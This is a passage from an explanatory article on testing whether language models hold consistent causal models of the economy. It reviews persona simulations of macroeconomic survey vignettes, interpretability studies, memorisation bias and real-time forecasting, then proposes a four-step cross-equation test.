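They then trained new networks on simpler orbits, using coordinates instead of symbols, and varied how many past positions each network could take as input. The table shows how well the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from each network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
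|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, the network represented the force almost exactly, as Newton's approach requires. With 100 positions, it represented the ellipse instead and made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. The network with 100 positions would fail a test for Newton's law, even though it was more accurate and seems to have a compact and coherent model. Structural restrictions on economic forecasts can also rule out a coherent model because it differs from the expected one.

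Liu and colleagues didn't examine Vafa and colleagues' network for ellipses, so it may still have relied on piecemeal rules. They also didn't test whether altering the internal quantities they had found would change the predictions, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position, so the network could contain those quantities without using them.

The researchers suspect that a network that represents forces would make better predictions in unfamiliar situations than one that fits curves. That is plausible, because an ellipse fitted to past positions can't predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. But every planet in their data circled the same sun, so even the network that represented forces could not learn how a change in the sun's mass would affect an orbit.

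### Taking forecasts off the usual route

The shortest-path taxi network and the original orbit network both made excellent predictions on familiar tasks, and their faults appeared only when they faced a detour or a new task. For a language model that forecasts the economy, the familiar cases are the combinations of growth, inflation and interest rates that published forecasts discuss. A question in which inflation rises while the central bank cuts rates sharply would be more like a detour. If the model's forecasts became inconsistent with each other there, the taxi replies suggest two possible explanations. The model may lack a usable account of how the quantities affect each other, or it may have one but misjudge the current situation. Describing that situation more fully in the prompt should help much more in the second case than in the first.

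## Language models as respondents in economists' surveys

Economists can't rerun the economy with a higher oil price, but they can ask people what they think would happen. When a question states the cause of a change, it is about an intervention, so the answers reveal more of a person's causal model than an ordinary forecast does. Researchers have now given a language model one such survey, almost word for word.

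### Four hypothetical shocks

Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, gave short hypothetical stories (vignettes) to about 2,200 US households and 1,100 economic experts. Respondents forecast unemployment and inflation a year ahead, once assuming nothing unusual happens and once assuming a shock. The difference between the two forecasts is the respondent's estimate of the shock's effect, and any general pessimism that raises both forecasts equally cancels out.

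There were four shocks:

- Oil costs $30 a barrel more because of production problems in the Middle East.
- The Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by half a point.
- Government spending grows 2.4 points faster than usual because of a new defence programme.
- Income tax rates rise by one point for a year.

Some respondents saw the opposite shocks, such as a fall in the oil price. For most of the analysis, Andre and colleagues reversed the signs of those answers and pooled them with the rest.

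Central banks usually raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so someone told only that rates had gone up could reasonably predict higher inflation. Respondents therefore read that the Federal Reserve had acted without changing its assessment of the economy.

The table shows how many people predicted the combination of changes that most economists would expect.

| Shock | Usual view | Experts who agreed | Households who agreed | Households who expected both to rise |
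|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher oil price | both rise | 59% | 49% | 49% |
| More government spending | inflation rises, unemployment falls | 68% | 20% | 26% |
| Higher interest rate | inflation falls, unemployment rises | 55% | 11% | 36% |
| Higher income tax | inflation falls, unemployment rises | 52% | 16% | 32% |

Households expected inflation and unemployment to rise together more often than they expected any other pair of changes, whatever the shock. But they did so far more often for oil than for government spending, so the cause made some difference to them. The average predictions, in percentage points, were:

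| Shock | Experts: inflation | Experts: unemployment | Households: inflation | Households: unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher oil price | +0.45 | +0.24 | +0.67 | +0.45 |
| More government spending | +0.30 | −0.31 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Higher interest rate | −0.15 | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Higher income tax | −0.11 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.30 |

An average near zero can hide strong disagreement. After extra government spending, 43% of households expected lower unemployment and 39% expected higher.

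These answers also allow a rough test of a structural restriction. Government spending, interest rates and taxes all affect the economy largely through demand. In a simple theory where demand affects prices only through the job market, inflation falls by k points for each point that unemployment rises, with the same k for all three shocks. The experts' averages in the table imply values of k of about 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. For the opposite shocks, the values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Sampling error could easily explain the differences within the second set, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 1.0 and 0.5 in the first.

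Households don't use this theory, since they expect higher interest rates and taxes to raise both inflation and unemployment. But they may still have a consistent model. When Andre and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking about, households were more likely than experts to mention that firms pass higher borrowing costs on to customers. Someone who thinks this effect is strong should expect a higher interest rate to raise prices.

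People's models can also change with context. In a further experiment with 1,521 households, Andre and colleagues prompted some to think about demand for firms' products before considering the interest rate shock. These households predicted less inflation. Andre and colleagues suggest that people may form their models "on the fly" from whatever the situation brings to mind. A language model whose forecasts shift with the surrounding text may therefore resemble human respondents in this respect.

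### The same vignettes with simulated people

In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) gave the vignettes to Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba released in July 2025. They had it play 500 households and 137 professional forecasters. Each household prompt described a real respondent to the 2019 Michigan survey, including the person's age, education, income and politics, and whether they expected prices and unemployment to rise. The prompt also included two Twitter posts and a level of confidence.

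The prompts for experts contained a career history, the direction of a real forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and documents from a web search. Only 47 of the career histories belonged to real forecasters, and a language model wrote the other 90. Because the survey is anonymous, Lin and colleagues matched histories to forecasts at random.

The simulated experts differed from the simulated households much as the real groups did. The simulated experts' answers were more tightly clustered and closer to textbook theory, and a large majority expected a higher oil price to raise both inflation and unemployment. Lin and colleagues measured the similarity between histograms of the simulated and real answers, with 1 being a perfect match. Across this and two other experiments, the similarity was around 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5. The simulated people agreed with one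 another more than real people do.

This comparison doesn't show whether the two forecasts fit together, because each histogram covers only one variable. Suppose half of a group expects inflation to rise by 0.5 points and half expects it to fall by 0.5, and the same is true of unemployment. The histograms would be the same whether those who expect higher inflation all expect higher unemployment or all expect lower unemployment. Qwen also answers questions about both variables in the same questionnaire, so it could adjust one answer to suit the other.

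The match became considerably worse when Lin and colleagues removed the survey respondents' own expectations from the prompts. Each respondent's expectations covered both prices and unemployment, so a link between the two in the simulated households' answers might come from the Michigan respondents and not from Qwen. Subtracting the baseline forecast removes some of this influence, but a persona's expectations could also affect how it responds to a shock.

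### Diagrams of the explanations

Lin and colleagues also asked the simulated people to explain their predictions. They turned each explanation into a diagram of causes and effects, as Andre and colleagues had done with households' accounts of the recent surge in inflation. If someone writes that dearer oil raises firms' costs, which firms then pass on to customers, the diagram is:

oil price → firms' costs → inflation

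Two smaller language models identified the arrows and discussed them until they agreed, and two graduate students checked the results. Lin and colleagues then pooled the arrows from each group. Their similarity score is the number of arrows that appear in both the human and the simulated pool, divided by the number that appear in either. If people and the model each use three arrows, with two in common, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

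The table shows the scores for the simulated people. The scores in brackets are for Qwen when it received only basic instructions about its role and task.

| Shock | Households: inflation | Households: unemployment | Experts: inflation | Experts: unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.87 (0.52) | 0.68 (0.43) | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.51) |
| Government spending | 0.65 (0.31) | 0.78 (0.34) | 0.76 (0.40) | 0.82 (0.46) |
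| Interest rate | 0.68 (0.46) | 0.70 (0.48) | 0.92 (0.42) | 0.63 (0.53) |
| Income tax | 0.85 (0.35) | 0.78 (0.33) | 0.70 (0.28) | 0.64 (0.44) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the detailed prompts made Qwen's mental models more like people's. But the score depends heavily on how varied the explanations are. Suppose people use 20 different arrows in total. A model that always gives the eight most common ones scores 8/20 = 0.4, even though people use all eight. With enough different personas, its explanations might include 16 of the 20 and score 0.8, even if no single explanation had become more human. Without the personas, Qwen's explanations were very uniform. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of explanations of the oil shock was 0.53 for households, 0.32 for the simulated households, and 0.16 for Qwen with basic instructions.

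The arrows also don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. Someone who thinks higher taxes make people work less draws the same arrow from taxes to labour supply as someone who thinks they make people work more, so two forecasters with opposite views can have identical diagrams. The simulated explanations contained more causal links on average than the human ones in all sixteen comparisons. For the effect of oil prices on unemployment, simulated experts gave an average of 6.1 links and real experts 3.7.

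A more basic problem is that an explanation may not describe how the model reached its forecast. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* compared a model's explanations with the internal concepts that contributed to its forecasts, and found that the two were often largely unrelated. The diagrams are therefore good evidence of the causal explanations Qwen can produce, but weaker evidence of how it makes its forecasts.

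### A persona's forecast and the model's own

When a prompt asks a language model to answer as a particular household, the model has to predict what that household would say, including its mistakes. If many households believe that higher interest rates raise inflation, an accurate simulation should give that answer too, even if the model's own forecast would be the opposite. When a persona's answers break a textbook restriction, the model may therefore be predicting people's answers accurately. To learn about the model's own view of the economy, a tester has to ask for its own forecast.

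Personas can also change more than the tester intends. The brain scan paper shows this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper sorts these features by topic and identifies 7,278 about economics and finance. Telling the model to be more risk-averse also changed features unrelated to risk, some by about as much as the risk-aversion feature.

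These side effects altered the model's decisions. In one experiment, the model chose between two equally risky projects, one of which was worth more. Even a very cautious investor should pick the more valuable one. When the researchers made the instruction to be risk-averse strong enough, the model switched to the less valuable project. It always chose the more valuable one when they increased the risk-aversion feature directly. So if a model playing a cautious economist gives forecasts that don't fit together, the instruction to be cautious may have disrupted its reasoning.

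### Fourteen forecasts from the same news

The brain scan study also comes closer to testing a model's forecasts of many variables. Google's Gemma-2-9B forecast fourteen quantities from the same news. For thirteen of them, its forecasts followed human survey forecasts about as closely as a language model's forecasts had in an earlier study.

A language model's forecasts can correlate highly with a survey's and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model always predicts twice the change in inflation that professionals expect. Its predictions correlate perfectly with theirs. But if its interest rate forecasts match theirs exactly, its inflation and interest rate forecasts won't be related to each other in the way the professionals' are.

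The exception was the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. During the 2008 financial crisis, professionals expected this rate to fall, but the model predicted a rise. Its stated reason was that frightened investors would move their money into safe assets. Strong demand for Treasury bills normally raises their price and lowers their interest rate, so this reasoning supports the opposite forecast. The model also did not account for the central bank's rate cuts.

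When the researchers increased the activity of a feature associated with quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to push interest rates down, the model predicted that rates would fall, and its answer mentioned the central bank's response. This suggests that the model contained the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. Strengthening a concept so closely tied to falling rates may also simply have pushed the model towards that answer.

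The language model relied most on concepts from financial markets when forecasting bond rates, and on corporate finance when forecasting business investment. It could be making each forecast by a separate association, or it could be using one model of the economy, since an economist with such a model would also think first about markets when forecasting bond rates and about companies when forecasting investment. Testing whether the forecasts fit together requires comparing them with each other, but the researchers compared each one with its own survey.

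### What the model may remember

The vignettes have the advantage that their shocks are hypothetical, so a model can't have memorized the outcomes. However, Qwen's training data could include reports of the human survey, because Andre and colleagues published their percentages and averages years before the data's cutoff, which Lin and colleagues put at October 2024 or earlier.

Lin and colleagues reply that developers are unlikely to have trained models on individual survey records, and that Qwen couldn't reproduce the human distributions without the detailed prompts. Neither point rules out that Qwen learned the typical answers in training. A model could reproduce those answers without individual records if its training data included the statement that most experts expect higher interest rates to reduce inflation. And without prompts that assign it different personas, Qwen gives similar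 answers each time, so it would fail to reproduce the spread of human opinion even if it had memorized the averages.

Their experiment with the 2025 Michigan survey is less exposed to this problem. They used data from 2024 to simulate how households would answer questions about inflation and house prices in 2025, after Qwen's training data ends. Since each simulated household began with a real person's expectations from 2024, the best baseline would be a forecast that repeated the 2024 answers.

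The risk that a model is recalling the answer is greatest in forecasts for real past dates. Kimi-K2, for instance, forecast a US interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which was exactly right. It explained this by applying the rule about quarter-point steps eight times to get from 3% to 5%. A skilled forecaster could have given the same explanation, but so could a model that recalled the answer and then found reasons for it.

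Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts under real and fictitious dates to detect such memories, and all three of their models failed. Their second test makes the same comparison but allows the model to use everything known by the real date, which is May 2005 in Kimi-K2's case. Under the real date, the model can draw on details that the prompt leaves out, such as what officials were saying at the time. It will have no such background when it forecasts the real future, so its accuracy on past dates may overstate how well it will do, even if it remembers no outcomes. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. All three models failed this test too, but because they had also failed the first, the second can't show how much of the problem comes from context and how much from remembered outcomes.

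Eliseev and Seleznev cite research in which telling models to ignore later events worked well on some tasks, and other studies in which later information still leaked into the answers. They also note that passing their tests wouldn't guarantee that a model is free of bias, and that simulations of survey respondents like those of Lin and colleagues may have similar problems. Instead of relying on instructions, researchers can train a series of models on text from before successive dates, but existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models.

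Memorized outcomes can also make a consistent forecaster fail a joint test. Suppose a language model forecasts both inflation and interest rates on the assumption that 0.6 of any inflation gap persists. After a gap of 3 points, it should forecast a gap of 1.8. But an unexpected fall in oil prices brought the gap down to 0.5, and the language model has partly memorized this, so it forecasts 1.15, midway between the two. If it has memorized nothing about interest rates, its inflation forecast implies a coefficient of 0.38 while its interest rate forecast still implies 0.6. The test would reject a single model of the world, although the coefficients differ only because the language model has memorized one series better than the other.

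### Forecasts made before the figures exist

Real-time studies avoid memorised outcomes by asking for a forecast before the figure is published. Zhao and colleagues did this for six months with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all released in 2025. The models searched the web and produced new estimates every hour until each official release. When the models continued for another five days, their estimates jumped to the published figure, which confirms that they will find an outcome if it is available.

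GPT-5 did as well overall as Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists. The overall score converts each estimate into a predicted movement in share prices at the moment of release and compares this prediction with the actual movement, so indicators that matter more to investors count for more.

In a live test, a model can still repeat forecasts it finds online, which professionals may already have made consistent. Zhao and colleagues checked for copying from Bloomberg and the Federal Reserve in three ways and found no evidence of it. Their sixteen indicators also allow few checks of accounting restrictions. They include real consumer spending and an index of its prices, but not nominal consumer spending. Adding a question about nominal spending would create an exact restriction, as with real and nominal GDP.

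### Whether a model acts on its forecasts

People who expect a recession may put off buying a car. A language model that predicts one in a survey does not act on its prediction, so its answer may be unrelated to how it would act if it had to make a decision.

Surveys of people have a similar weakness, which economists sometimes address by paying for good answers. Andre and colleagues offered some households an extra $0.50 if a randomly chosen prediction came within 0.2 points of the experts' average. These households spent about 40 seconds (roughly a quarter) longer on the vignettes. The share of their inflation predictions that went in the usual direction rose by 4 percentage points, but their unemployment predictions didn't improve. The unusual answers therefore don't seem to come mainly from a lack of effort. It is unclear what would serve as a comparable incentive for a language model.

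Zhao and colleagues report how much money their models' estimates would have made in prediction markets. But the researchers placed the simulated bets, staking a dollar each hour on whichever range contained the model's latest estimate, so the models never decided whether to bet or how much to risk. The returns show how good the estimates were compared with the market's, but not whether a model would rely on them.

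A more direct test would compare a stated probability with choices made in separate sessions. A tester could offer the model a choice between $100 if there is a recession and $100 with a known probability, and vary that probability. Because the prize is the same, a model that prefers $100 to nothing should choose the recession bet whenever it considers a recession more likely than the known probability, regardless of its risk aversion. If it gives a recession a 30% probability but switches to the other bet once the known probability passes 15%, its stated probability and its choices don't reflect the same belief.

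The model would need to do the same amount of reasoning in both tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* shows that a model's stated beliefs shift as it reasons, so a quick answer could differ from a considered choice for that reason alone. The tester would also have to avoid personas or use the same one throughout. Otherwise, the stated probability and the choice might come from different characters.

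### Cross-variable tests of a model's own forecasts

Published cross-equation tests of a language model's own economic forecasts are hard to find. Lin and colleagues have pairs of forecasts for four shocks, but the forecasts come from personas, and the study compares them with people's forecasts one variable at a time. The brain-scan study covers fourteen variables and Zhao and colleagues cover sixteen, but both assess the forecasts one at a time. Researchers could use the vignettes for such a test by asking for the model's own view, putting the inflation and unemployment questions in separate sessions, and checking whether the three demand shocks imply the same k.

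The nearest alternative is to build economic theory into the forecaster's training data. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025) fit a structural model of the economy to early historical data, use it to generate millions of artificial histories, and train a transformer on a mixture of these and real data. The transformer forecasts at least as well as a standard statistical method, and its advantage is greatest when most of the training data are artificial.

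This network only forecasts numbers, so its results are weak evidence about what general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude believe about the economy. But it could help researchers check a cross-equation test. The artificial histories obey the structural model's restrictions exactly, apart from random shocks, so a network trained only on them should nearly satisfy those restrictions if it has learned well. If the test still rejected its forecasts, the researchers would have to find out whether the network had failed to learn the restrictions or the test was too strict.

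## A cross-equation test designed for a language model

Applying the economists' tests to a language model has two advantages over applying them to people. The tester can ask as many questions as they can afford, and they control what information the model has when it answers. The four-step protocol proposed below uses both advantages. Most of its parts come from published studies, but no published study appears to have run the whole protocol.

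Step 1 checks that the answers are consistent with definitions. Steps 2 and 3 test whether a single perceived law of motion, Â, fits the answers, first for ordinary forecasts and then for questions about interventions. Step 4 compares forecasts with outcomes in economies that the tester has invented.

### The histories and the questions

The prompt gives eight quarters of a country's inflation and unemployment, along with the long-run average of each. Without a search tool, the model forecasts inflation and unemployment one, two and three quarters ahead. It answers each of the six questions in a fresh session so that it can't fit one answer to another. Every question asks for the average of the possible outcomes, so that the model has no reason to answer higher or lower than it expects. Fifty such histories give 300 answers.

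Some of the histories should come from real countries, in quarters after the model's training cutoff, and the rest from invented countries. Disguising an older real history isn't enough. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes earlier experiments in which models often reproduced economic figures from before their cutoffs almost exactly, despite masking and instructions to respect the historical date. The invented histories can't be in the training data, because the tester generates them. But a model has no information about an invented country's central bank and may use a simpler rule there than it would for the United States, so the tester should estimate Â separately for real and invented countries.

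The histories should also include some countries with high inflation and low unemployment, some with the reverse, and some with high or low values of both. If unemployment were always half as far above its average as inflation was above its own, the tester could measure only the combined effect of the two. Irrelevant details should not affect the forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev propose a general check for this: sample many forecasts from each of several prompts that ought to be equivalent, then compare the distributions. Here the tester could change only the invented country's name.

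*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-variable experiment of this kind on models from 2023 and 2024. Each model saw a chart of 40 past values of an invented series, in which a fraction ρ of any gap persisted, and forecast later values. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made one-step forecasts that implied roughly the right persistence, but their five-step forecasts implied too much, especially when the true persistence was low, so no single ρ fitted both. *Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) found a similar tendency in people, who overreacted to the latest value, most strongly at long horizons and for series with little persistence.

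The models' error in persistence may correspond to only a small error in their forecasts. If ρ is 0.4, a gap of one point should move the five-step forecast by 0.4⁵, or 0.01 points. A model that moves it by 0.08 points appears to use a persistence of 0.6, because 0.6⁵ is 0.08, yet its forecast is off by only 0.07 points. A test should therefore compare the forecasts themselves rather than the persistence they imply, and use short horizons, where the responses are large enough to measure.

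Bini and colleagues also found that telling the three large models the general form of the process made their one-step forecasts more biased. The prompt should therefore present the figures without suggesting a method.

### Step 1: accounting restrictions

In two more sessions per country, the tester asks for next quarter's labour force and the number of people unemployed. With the unemployment rate from the main questions, these should satisfy

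number unemployed = unemployment rate × labour force

The tester can measure a violation of the identity in people, as the number unemployed minus the rate times the labour force, or in rates, as the number unemployed divided by the labour force, minus the stated rate. Both residuals are zero when the identity holds, but a given error in people is a larger error in rates when the labour force is smaller. A discrepancy of 100,000 people is 0.06 percentage points in a labour force of 170 million and 5 points in one of 2 million, so a tolerance of 100,000 people would accept almost any answer about a small country. A tolerance in rates makes more sense here because the later steps use rates.

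Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, use this same identity to show that the choice also affects attempts to repair the forecasts. Suppose a researcher simulates many possible futures and keeps only those that come close to satisfying the identity. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points allows a discrepancy of 2,000 people in a labour force of 2 million, but 4,000 in a labour force of 4 million. It therefore keeps more of the futures with a large labour force than a fixed tolerance in people would. The two methods produce different forecasts even though they impose the same identity.

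*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* gives a more dramatic example of why scale matters. Its forecast accounts were typically out of balance by 3.7% of the gross amounts, and the researchers then made them balance exactly in two ways. When they let the items with the most uncertain forecasts absorb most of the adjustment, squared-error accuracy didn't fall significantly. When they penalized a dollar's adjustment equally for every item, the forecasts became far worse than predicting the average change, because an amount that is tiny relative to a company's total assets can be very large relative to its smallest items.

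A violation of 3.7% isn't necessarily small either. In the earlier example of a labour force of 170 million, a rate of 4.5% and 8.2 million unemployed, the two sides of the identity differ by 3.5% of their sum. But 8.2 million people are 4.8% of the labour force, which is 0.3 percentage points above the 4.5% rate, and the unemployment rate changes by less than that in many quarters. With errors of this size, one of a model's forecasts could imply that unemployment is about to rise while another implies that it is about to fall.

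Even a consistent forecaster who reports averages can violate the identity very slightly, because the rate and the labour force may vary together. The tester can remove this effect by stating next quarter's labour force in the prompt.

Passing step 1 shows very little about how a forecaster thinks. Hu and Kang illustrate this with two stores with expected sales of 40 and 60 units, whose managers then fix the total at 85. Six reasonable procedures for meeting that total gave the first store between 27.5 and 51.1 units. All six pairs add up to 85, so checking the total can't distinguish the procedures. Step 1 mainly guards against false alarms in the later steps, which may fail simply because a model's answers in different sessions don't describe the same labour market.

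### Step 2: the horizon restriction

Measure inflation, π, and unemployment, u, as gaps from their long-run averages, and suppose a forecaster believes that:

next quarter's π = 0.8π − 0.2u

next quarter's u = 0.1π + 0.9u

The matrix Â contains the four coefficients:

| | Effect of inflation now | Effect of unemployment now |
|---|---|---|
| On inflation next quarter | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| On unemployment next quarter | 0.1 | 0.9 |

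Write f(h) for the pair of forecasts for h quarters ahead. If the forecaster always uses the same linear law, and inflation and unemployment are all that matters, then

f(h+1) = Â f(h)

In a country where inflation is 2 points above average and unemployment 1 point above, the forecasts are:

| Quarters ahead | Inflation gap | Unemployment gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
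| 3 | 0.49 | 1.11 |

For instance, the inflation forecast for quarter three is 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 1.13 = 0.49. It depends on the unemployment forecast for quarter two, so the restriction links answers about different variables as well as different dates. The tester doesn't need to wait for outcomes, and the forecaster's law doesn't have to be right.

The tester starts by estimating Â from the forecasts for quarters one and two. One country gives two equations, which isn't enough to find four coefficients. Add a second country, where inflation is at its average and unemployment is 2 points above. The same forecaster predicts gaps of −0.40 and 1.80 for quarter one and −0.68 and 1.58 for quarter two. Calling the two coefficients for inflation a and b, the tester now has

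1.40a + 1.10b = 0.90

−0.40a + 1.80b = −0.68

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = −0.2. The unemployment forecasts give the other two coefficients in the same way.

With only two countries, some Â will almost always fit quarters one and two exactly, whether or not the forecaster has a model. Fifty countries give 100 equations for the same four coefficients. The tester then uses Â to predict the quarter-three forecasts from the quarter-two forecasts, which adds 100 equations and no new coefficients. The tester can also estimate a second matrix from quarters two and three, which should match the first.

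Real answers vary a little from run to run, so they won't fit exactly. Suppose each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The gap between the stated inflation forecast for quarter three and the one computed from Â then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 + 0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.13. A forecaster who repeated the quarter-two figure of 0.90 for quarter three in the first country would have a gap of 0.41, about three times that standard deviation.

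Goldstein and Gorodnichenko (2019), in *What Else Can We Learn from Survey Expectations?*, estimated the perceived law in this way for inflation, recovering its perceived persistence from forecasts at several horizons. They used differences between respondents in the same quarter, whereas the proposed test uses differences between countries. The method also avoids a difficulty in Hou and Wang's work on household surveys, where forecasters see the economy only through imperfect signals. The forecast for quarter one already includes the forecaster's interpretation of the latest figures, whatever it is, and the step from quarter one to quarter two depends only on Â.

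A forecaster can pass step 2 by following a consistent law that contains no link between inflation and unemployment. One who repeats the latest figures for every future quarter satisfies the restriction exactly, with an Â that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One who shrinks each gap by a fixed percentage every quarter, without considering the other variable, also satisfies it exactly. The tester therefore has to report the off-diagonal coefficients as well as the fit.

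### Step 3: the intervention restriction

The tester next asks the model what would happen if something raised this quarter's inflation by one point and left everything else unchanged. Subtracting the ordinary forecast from the new one gives the effect. If Â is a causal law, the effects one quarter ahead must match its first column, with inflation 0.8 points higher and unemployment 0.1 points higher. The effects of raising unemployment by one point should match the second column. Two quarters ahead, the effects of higher inflation should match the first column of Â × Â, with inflation 0.62 points higher and unemployment 0.17 points higher.

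The tester can measure small effects by averaging over countries. If each answer has a random error of 0.1 points, the difference between two answers has an error of about 0.14, and the average of 50 such differences has a standard error of about 0.02. An effect of 0.1 points on unemployment would then be about five standard errors from zero.

Learning that inflation was higher is different from learning that something raised it. Suppose the model has this quarter's inflation figure but not yet its unemployment figure, and believes that inflation surprises usually come from strong demand. If inflation turns out one point higher than expected, it may conclude that unemployment is probably half a point lower. Its forecasts then change by

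inflation: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × (−0.5) = +0.90

unemployment: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35

So the same forecaster, using the same Â, predicts lower unemployment when told that inflation is higher, but predicts higher unemployment if something pushes inflation up. Neither prediction is a mistake. A tester who wants the first column of Â has to state that unemployment hasn't changed.

Even that isn't always enough, because inflation can be a sign of something the prompt doesn't mention. A forecaster might think that a country's inflation simply follows the price of oil, and that expensive oil destroys jobs. This forecaster would predict high unemployment when inflation is high, and could pass step 2 perfectly with the Â above. But if the government raised inflation some other way while oil stayed cheap, the forecaster would expect no effect on unemployment. As in the earlier example of credit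 and house prices, the ordinary forecasts wouldn't reveal this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves that a learner who has only observations can't eliminate the risk of being wrong about interventions, however many observations it collects. Step 3 is therefore necessary for any claim about causal beliefs.

The oil example also shows that a model can fail step 3 without being incoherent. To check whether a failure reflects incoherence, the tester can also ask how the model's forecasts would change if it learned something new, for example that statisticians had revised last quarter's inflation up by a point and left unemployment unchanged. If these answers match Â but the answers about interventions don't, the model may be distinguishing between observing a change and causing one, as a forecaster with a causal model should. If neither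 set matches Â, the forecasts and the hypothetical answers probably don't come from the same law.

The wording of the intervention is the weakest part of this step. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes a textbook definition by Judea Pearl and two co-authors: "When we intervene on a variable in a model, we fix its value." That is clear inside a model, but no government can fix the value of inflation without changing anything else. If the prompt attributes a one-point rise in prices to a higher sales tax, the language model may reasonably forecast that shoppers will spend less. If the prompt states only that inflation is one point higher "for no other reason", it describes something that no economist has written about.

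The tester should choose the wording of the action before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the tester could explain away any mismatch by deciding that the language model's answers were about some other action. The same paper shows that if we accept an action as the intended intervention only when the results match the prediction, then every causal model that fits the observations also counts as correct about interventions. Preferably, the tester should also use several different actions. If a language model gives similar effects for a sales tax, a rise in regulated rents and an abstract change, it is probably responding to the inflation they have in common.

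### Step 4: forecast errors in invented economies

The first three steps don't use outcomes, but Hou and Wang's test does, because it checks whether forecast errors for inflation predict later forecast errors for unemployment, and vice versa. In survey data, they had to infer what signals people receive, and several of the doubts about their results came from that inference. In an invented economy, the tester doesn't have to infer the signals because the tester chooses them.

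Economists have done this with people for a single variable. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, point out that survey researchers don't know the true process or everything the respondents know, so they can't easily tell poor information from poor reasoning. In the paper's laboratory experiment, participants forecast an invented series for 40 periods. They knew its exact equation and all its past values, and some also received a noisy private signal of the current value. Most people acted as if the series were more persistent than it was. Among those who overreacted to news, this mistake contributed to the overreaction in 80% of cases, and excessive trust in the private signal was the sole cause in 13%.

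The tester simulates an economy with two variables, inflation and unemployment, and a known A. In each episode, the tester gives the language model the true figures up to last quarter and asks it to forecast the current quarter. In a fresh session, the tester gives it the same figures plus a noisy report on each variable for the current quarter, and asks it to forecast the next quarter. The tester then regresses the errors in the next-quarter forecasts on the errors in the current-quarter forecasts, controlling for the current quarter's true values.

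This design removes the main objections to the survey version. The reports are separate and the tester draws their errors independently, so neither a mixed signal nor correlated noise can explain a link. The model always knows last quarter's true figures, so its uncertainty about the current quarter comes only from new shocks, which the tester can also make independent. Doing so rules out correlated priors, which could make a household that perceives no link appear to perceive one. The signs of the two cross-coefficients should then match the signs of the off-diagonal entries of Â.

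With the Â used above, and reports whose errors are as large as the shocks, the model should give each report a weight of one half. The cross-coefficients are then half the entries of Â, or 0.05 from inflation errors to unemployment errors and −0.10 in the other direction. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the tester would need at least 2,000 episodes for the 0.05 coefficient to reach two standard errors, far more than the 152 quarters in Hou and Wang's longest household sample. But the tester drew the shocks and can subtract them from the errors, which reduces the number of episodes needed to about 330.

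In the invented economy, the tester can make A diagonal so that neither variable affects the other. Any link in the model's forecasts must then come from its own beliefs or from chance patterns in the figures. Renaming the two series "X" and "Y" would help to separate these two sources. If the link disappears with the names, the model associates it with inflation and unemployment in general. The tester can also replace the separate reports with a mixed one, to see whether both cross-coefficients turn negative as the theory predicts.

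The model might misinterpret the reports. Hou and Wang assume that forecasters know how their signals work, but a language model might treat two reports on one economy as sharing errors even when told otherwise. People made the opposite mistake in experiments by He and Kučinskas, which Duffy and colleagues cite. When relevant information was split between two correlated series, they neglected the correlation. A language model that did the same might show no link in step 4 after giving a clear one in step 3. That would suggest that it can describe a relationship between inflation and unemployment when asked directly, but doesn't use it to interpret news.

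### Noisy answers

Random variation in the answers biases Â as well as making the results of step 2 noisier. For example, suppose a single variable has a true coefficient of 0.8, and the forecasts for quarter one, before any random error, have a variance of 1 across countries. If the error in each answer has a variance of 0.25, the coefficient estimated from quarters one and two is 0.8 × 1/1.25 = 0.64. By quarter two, the variance of the forecasts has fallen to 0.64, so the same error biases the estimate more. The coefficient estimated from quarters two and three is 0.8 × 0.64/0.89 = 0.58. A forecaster who used 0.8 throughout would therefore seem to have used different coefficients in different quarters.

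With two variables, noise can even create a false link between them. Suppose a forecaster believes that 0.9 of the unemployment gap persists and that inflation has no effect on it. If the underlying forecasts of the two variables have a correlation of 0.5 across countries, and only the unemployment answers are noisy, the regression gives unemployment a coefficient of 0.68 and inflation one of 0.11. Inflation gets a positive coefficient because it is correlated with the underlying unemployment forecast, which the noisy answer measures imperfectly. This false link is almost as large as the 0.137 that Hou and Wang estimated for households.

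The remedy is to ask for the quarter-one forecast twice, in different words and different sessions, and use one answer as an instrument for the other. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) sets out the algebra. In the one-variable case, let a and b be the two answers for quarter one and c the answer for quarter two. The estimate is

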